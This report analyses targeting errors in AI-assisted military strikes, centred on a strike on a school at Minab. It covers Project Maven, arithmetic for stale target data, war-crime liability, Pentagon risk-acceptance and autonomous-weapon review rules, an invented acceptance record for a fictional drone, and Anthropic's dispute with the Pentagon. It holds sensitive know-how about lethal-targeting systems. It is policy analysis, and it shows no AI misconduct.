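In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's specialist office, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Intercept (2026) reported that officials had also prevented the remaining staff from investigating Minab. Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from 10 people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

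Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That seems likely in general, since staff assigned to look for schools near a naval base would have a good chance of finding one next door. But the staff cuts can't explain how the error began, because the label had already been wrong for years, including while the programme was running. Its staff may never have reviewed targets in Iran, or may have lacked access to the 2019 note. More staff would help most if they could see the relevant intelligence and correct the database.

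The shortage of targeting specialists began earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

### What a classifier's error rate leaves out

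If testers had checked Maven's recommendations against the official target database, they would have counted the school as a correct answer, because the database listed it as military. The software could also have passed an image-recognition test by correctly finding a building at those coordinates. Testers measuring the weapon's accuracy would have counted the strike as a success too, because the missiles hit the building that officers had selected.

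A military therefore needs a separate error rate for its target data. If a share c of the military buildings on a list turn civilian each year, and nobody has rechecked the list for t years, then:

share of entries now wrong = 1 − (1 − c)^t

If 0.5 percent of the buildings on a target list change each year, about 4.9 percent of the list will be wrong after 10 years, or 49 buildings out of 1,000. To keep this kind of error below 0.1 percent, analysts would have to recheck the list about every 73 days. The true rate probably differs between barracks, warehouses and offices, but a military could estimate it by comparing old and new images of a sample of sites.

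Pre-strike checks reduce errors only if people carry them out. If officers compare 90 percent of the 1,000 targets with current images and notice 90 percent of the changes, about nine of the 49 wrong entries will remain. If they have time to compare only 20 percent, about 40 will remain, even though the classifier's accuracy is the same.

| What to measure | What is known about Minab |
|---|---|
| Time since someone last compared the target's label with current evidence | The label dated from before the building became a school |
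| Share of analysts' corrections that reach the database, and how long they take | The 2019 note never reached it |
| Share of targets checked against current images before a strike | Not public |
| Share of warnings about old data that commanders override | CNN's sources described bypassed warnings but gave no share |

Checking the date of the latest image is not enough to catch an error like this. The New York Times reportedly found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If that date is right, the imagery probably showed signs that the site had changed, and whoever used it missed them or didn't look for them.

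A data audit is much cheaper than live weapon trials. Checking a 1 percent error limit would take 299 error-free results with either method, but in an audit, analysts would only have to compare each randomly chosen target with current imagery, maps and websites. They could do this in peacetime and repeat it as the target list aged, though some mistakes would not show up in those sources.

An error rate could be low and still include a disaster on this scale. If Minab had been the only mistake in 1,000 attacks, the rate of false engagements would have been 0.1 percent. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, and nobody has published how many other targets were wrong. A military therefore needs both a stricter limit for schools and hospitals and a fresh check of every building that could be a school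 or hospital.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources. Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

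This is a sensible use of AI, because comparing thousands of entries with maps and photographs is slow work for people. Suppose the new software flags 90 percent of the 49 wrong entries in a list of 1,000 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 951. Analysts would have about 92 flagged entries to examine, 44 of them actually wrong. At half an hour each, that would take 46 hours, or less than a day for a team of ten. The software would miss the other five wrong entries, so officers would still need to check some of the unflagged targets.

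The changes don't fully solve the problem of missing links. Maven can't correct the official databases, so a person still has to copy each correction into them. If no one does, an analyst could mark a school in Maven while the central database continued to list it as a base, much as happened with the 2019 note. Better flags also won't help if commanders bypass them, which CNN's sources said happened before the strike.

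Public sources also contain errors. Iran could add a fake school to an online map to protect a real base, so the military can't remove every target with a civilian listing. But a false listing should lead to another check, which does far less harm than an attack on a real school.

### Recklessness and feasible precautions

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission believed American forces had launched an indiscriminate attack and gone "beyond mere negligence". It concluded that they had aimed at the building itself rather than hitting it by accident during an attack on the base, though that does not mean they knew it was a school.

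The mission instead accused them of recklessness, meaning they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that, according to the mission, the United States had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The New York Times' account of the preliminary American inquiry mentions only the old building data. If both accounts are right, there were two mistakes to catch, one about the building and one about who was inside.

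Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. Just Security largely agrees, because the building was fixed, the site was easy to observe, and its civilian use was visible in unclassified images. A commander could reply that nobody can recheck every target in the first hours of a war, but that would be a much better defence for striking a missile launcher found ten minutes earlier than for striking a building that had been on file for over a decade.

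It is less certain whether the failure was a war crime. American practice protects an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believes that a target is lawful. Just Security argued in March that prosecutors would need to prove intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, and that even gross negligence would not be enough. The United States never joined that treaty. The UN mission accepted recklessness as enough. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

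CNN's July report makes the accusation of recklessness stronger than it was in March. Just Security had doubted that commanders would be liable unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. CNN's sources described warnings about old intelligence on targets in Iran, but it isn't clear that any warning named the school. The warnings might show only that commanders knew of a general risk, not that they knew this building was civilian.

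Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would need to show that a service member had a duty to verify the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it, at least through negligence. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But it could be hard to tie the failure to one person when the analyst wrote a note, the lawyers saw only the label, and several offices shared responsibility for checking the data. Investigators would also need to find out whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones.

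Measuring the error rate of target data could affect such cases, because ignoring a known rate is evidence of carelessness. Some officials may therefore prefer not to measure it. Requiring every command to audit its target list would remove that choice and give a careful commander a good reason to delay a strike.

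## Accepting the remaining risk and withdrawing a fielded system

At Minab, several offices shared responsibility for an outdated entry in a target database, and apparently no official had formally accepted the risk that the entry was wrong. American weapons rules are meant to prevent this by requiring a named official to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards.

### Who signs

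The Pentagon's safety standard rates each hazard by severity and probability. Department policy then determines who may accept it.

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Rate of false engagements that could kill |
|---|---|---|
| High | The armed service's acquisition executive, usually an assistant secretary | More than one in 1,000 attacks |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs | Between one in 1,000 and one in a million |
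| Medium or Low | The program manager | Less than one in a million |

The official accepting the risk must sign before the program exposes anyone to the hazard. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree to any High or Serious risk. Nobody signs on behalf of civilians near the target, who bear much of the risk of a false engagement.

Counting errors per flight hour instead of per attack can also change who signs to accept a drone's risk, because it can move that risk from High to Serious.

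### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon generally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. At the first review they have little more than a design and a test plan, so they usually can't compare a measured error rate with a limit until the second. Laboratory work and field experiments need neither review, according to Breaking Defense.

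Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, as are many supervised weapons that defend bases and ships. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and fire only at equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies could therefore have an autonomous cannon without that approval, and could fire it at tanks it happened to come near. The equipment targeted may have people inside, as tanks usually do. Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone, so the exemption may cover some weapons that are hard to distinguish from offensive ones.

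The deputy defense secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", though not the legal review. A waiver may be reasonable for a weapon that troops need next week, but the deputy secretary should set an expiry date for it and order the missing tests. Otherwise the weapon could stay in service without those tests for years after the emergency ends.

Very little is public about how often any of this happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped answering the question. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes an unnamed official who said in August 2023 that the department had started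 the process but the details were classified.

Congress has since required regular reports from the defense secretary on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no public count of approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the review into law. That would make the review harder to abolish but not necessarily more open to the public.

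### What an acceptance record should contain

A signature is much more useful if the record shows what the official believed when signing. The record below uses invented figures for the Tarn-2, a fictional drone that finds armoured vehicles and attacks them after an operator approves each target.

| Entry | Record for the Tarn-2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Limit | False engagements in no more than 1% of attacks |
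| Reason for the limit | Crews with the current missile make false engagements in 3% of similar attacks. Over 400 attacks, the limit allows an average of four instead of 12. |
| Test evidence on identification | One wrong recommendation in 473 realistic trials, which shows a rate below 1% at 95% confidence |
| Test evidence on aim | No stray impacts in 750 flights, which shows a rate below 0.4% at 95% confidence |
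| Assumed catch rate | 50%. Reviewers stopped 56 of 93 planted errors (60%), and the record uses the low end of the margin of error. They also rejected 10% of correct recommendations. |
| Operating conditions | Armoured vehicles in open country, at least 2 km from any village, in daylight and clear weather, with a working video link and at most 12 recommendations per reviewer per hour |
| Accepted by | The service's acquisition executive, with the agreement of the crews' representative |
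| Senior review | Not required, because an operator selects each target |
| Events that reopen the decision | New software, a new type of target, new enemy camouflage, a heavier workload for reviewers, two confirmed false engagements within a block of 100 attacks, or the passage of 12 months |

Anyone who reads this record can check the official's arithmetic. Out of 1,000 recommendations, at most 10 are wrong. Reviewers stop five of those and approve the other five, along with 891 of the 990 correct ones. Misidentification then causes 5 false engagements in 896 attacks, or about 0.56 percent. Adding 0.4 percent for stray impacts gives 0.96 percent, just under the limit.

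The record also shows that the catch rate is the most important assumption. If it fell from 50 to 40 percent, the total would rise to about 1.07 percent, above the drone's limit. A commander who doubled the reviewers' workload might not realize that this could invalidate the approval, so the record lists a change in workload among the events that reopen the decision.

### Counting errors after fielding

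Once a weapon is in use, investigators often can't find out what it hit. Suppose a drone makes 200 attacks, and investigators establish the truth about 80 of them and find that two hit the wrong target. The error rate could be anywhere from 1 percent, if the other 120 attacks all hit the right target, to 61 percent, if none of them did.

The rate among the 80 known cases is 2.5 percent, but those cases may not be typical. Investigators learn most about places that friendly troops later capture or that journalists can reach. A military can reduce this bias by choosing attacks at random and investigating them more thoroughly. If 80 randomly chosen attacks included two false engagements, the plausible range would be about 0.3 to 9 percent, which is still wide but much narrower than 1 to 61 percent.

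Comparing two independent lists of mistakes can show how many both have missed. Suppose the military finds 10 false engagements and an outside group finds 15, with five on both lists. The outside group found half of the military's cases. If it also found half of all the cases, then:

total ≈ (10 × 15) / 5 = 30

The two lists contain 20 different cases, so about 10 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both groups are likely to miss the same obscure incidents.

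Near misses, such as when a reviewer rejects a recommendation to attack a bus, can reveal a problem sooner than false engagements do. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, there are four near misses for every false engagement. But crews may hide near misses if they expect punishment. American civil aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, collect their reports and remove their names. A military could give the job to an office outside the crews' chain of command.

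Some changes should trigger a new review even if nobody has reported an error. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to check that new software hasn't weakened critical safety features. A change of mission is easier to overlook because the weapon stays the same. If a commander began using the Tarn-2 against supply trucks, its 473 trials would not show how often it mistook a farmer's truck for a military one.

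### A rule for suspending use

The Tarn-2's record requires its commander to ground the drones after two confirmed false engagements within a block of 100 attacks. If p is the rate of confirmed false engagements and the errors are independent, the chance that a block triggers the rule is:

1 − (1 − p)^100 − 100 × p × (1 − p)^99

The second term is the chance of no confirmed errors, and the third is the chance of exactly one. If investigators find only one in every five errors, p is a fifth of the true rate.

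| True rate of false engagements | Chance of suspension if investigators find every error | Chance if they find one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 26% | 2% |
| 5% | 96% | 26% |
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 60% |

With good investigations, the rule almost always catches a drone with an error rate five times its limit, but it also suspends some drones that are within their limit. Over 400 attacks, a drone with an error rate of 0.5 percent, half its limit, would have about a 31 percent chance of being suspended at least once. These suspensions are probably acceptable if an inquiry takes a few days and crews can use another weapon in the meantime.

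With poor investigations, the rule would miss the 5 percent drone about three times in four. This gives a military an incentive not to look for its mistakes, since it would then rarely have to suspend a weapon. One remedy is to require a minimum number of random investigations and to ground the weapon if nobody carries them out.

The rule treats all false engagements alike, so officials should add a stricter rule for the worst cases, such as grounding the drones after a single attack on a school. Any commander should be able to suspend the weapon, but only the official who accepted the risk should be able to return it to service. For a missile-defence system, switching to manual control may be safer than a complete shutdown, which would leave people undefended.

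### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who may judge whether an AI model is reliable enough for a military use. The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

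Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Pentagon officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said Anthropic based its limits on what it knows about how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. Language models are hard to test, which supports his caution, but neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have published an error rate for Claude in choosing targets.

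The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict the military more than the law does. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting in February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

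Supporters of the Pentagon worry about how a vendor's limits would affect it in a crisis. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have restricted it little at the time, but its needs could change during a war.

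The Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how much risk to accept, because it answers to an elected government. But "any lawful use" doesn't settle whether a model is reliable enough, because the law of war sets no error rate. The department would still need a limit on errors and evidence that Claude stays within it. The department and cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision, but the department's manual for operational testing doesn't yet cover generative AI.

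Anthropic knows more than the military about how its models fail, but it can't see the military's prompts or how the military uses the answers. A blanket ban also treats a weapon over open ocean the same as one over a city. It would be sensible for the company to disclose known failures and decline to sell for uses it considers unsafe, and for the military to test the model and formally accept the risk. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But a less cautious company could win the contract, so this arrangement protects civilians only if the military's own limit is sound.

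### The lawsuits

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. As Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, he issued two designations under different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

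On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated the law on supply-chain risks. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The government had already appealed an earlier, temporary order in the case.

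On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorized work. The majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

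On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic cited the limits of current models as a reason to keep them out of such weapons. At the May hearing, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could also justify excluding the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

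### The new rules for AI suppliers

Trump's June memorandum on national-security AI, NSPM-11, sets out the government's position on the dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

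It is unclear whether these clauses prohibit limits like Anthropic's. A contractual limit on use gives the company no technical means to stop the military from using a model. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to drop AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. Companies that want to keep their contracts will probably assume that the clauses prohibit such limits.

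The clauses also leave the power to suspend a system with the government. If a supplier discovered that its model had begun labelling ambulances as troop carriers, it could warn the military but could not switch the model off. This restriction is reasonable because a sudden shutdown during an attack could kill troops. Because the supplier can only warn, the acceptance record should name an official who must respond to such a warning and specify the deadline for that response.

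*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz assessing the memorandum. Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, and would give that decision to Congress. Horowitz welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on holding commanders accountable, but its sentence about commanders concerns free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not mention false engagements.

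### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who accepts the risk of new weapons. He announced it on 30 September with "service-like authorities" and said it would move decisions and money closer to front-line units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, will measure success by how quickly an operational problem gets a solution that troops can use at scale. Its leaders also said that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

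A memorandum of 30 November gave the team until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's purchasing and service-like authorities. Vincent reported that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has. The start-up funds also depend on a bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

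The published accounts of these plans don't specify who would accept residual risk or whether the senior review would change. If "service-like" includes an acquisition executive, as Special Operations Command already has, an official inside the new command might be able to accept even High risks. The troops' representative, who must agree, might then work for the same commander as that official. Decisions would be faster, and people who know the fighting would make them, but outsiders would have fewer chances to object to a high error rate.

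The Senate committee's draft bill also proposes a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association says the command's listed duties include training, doctrine and preparing forces, but not buying weapons. Under that version, the armed services might remain responsible for accepting the risk. Congress could settle this by specifying who signs for each level of risk and requiring at least one signature from outside the command.
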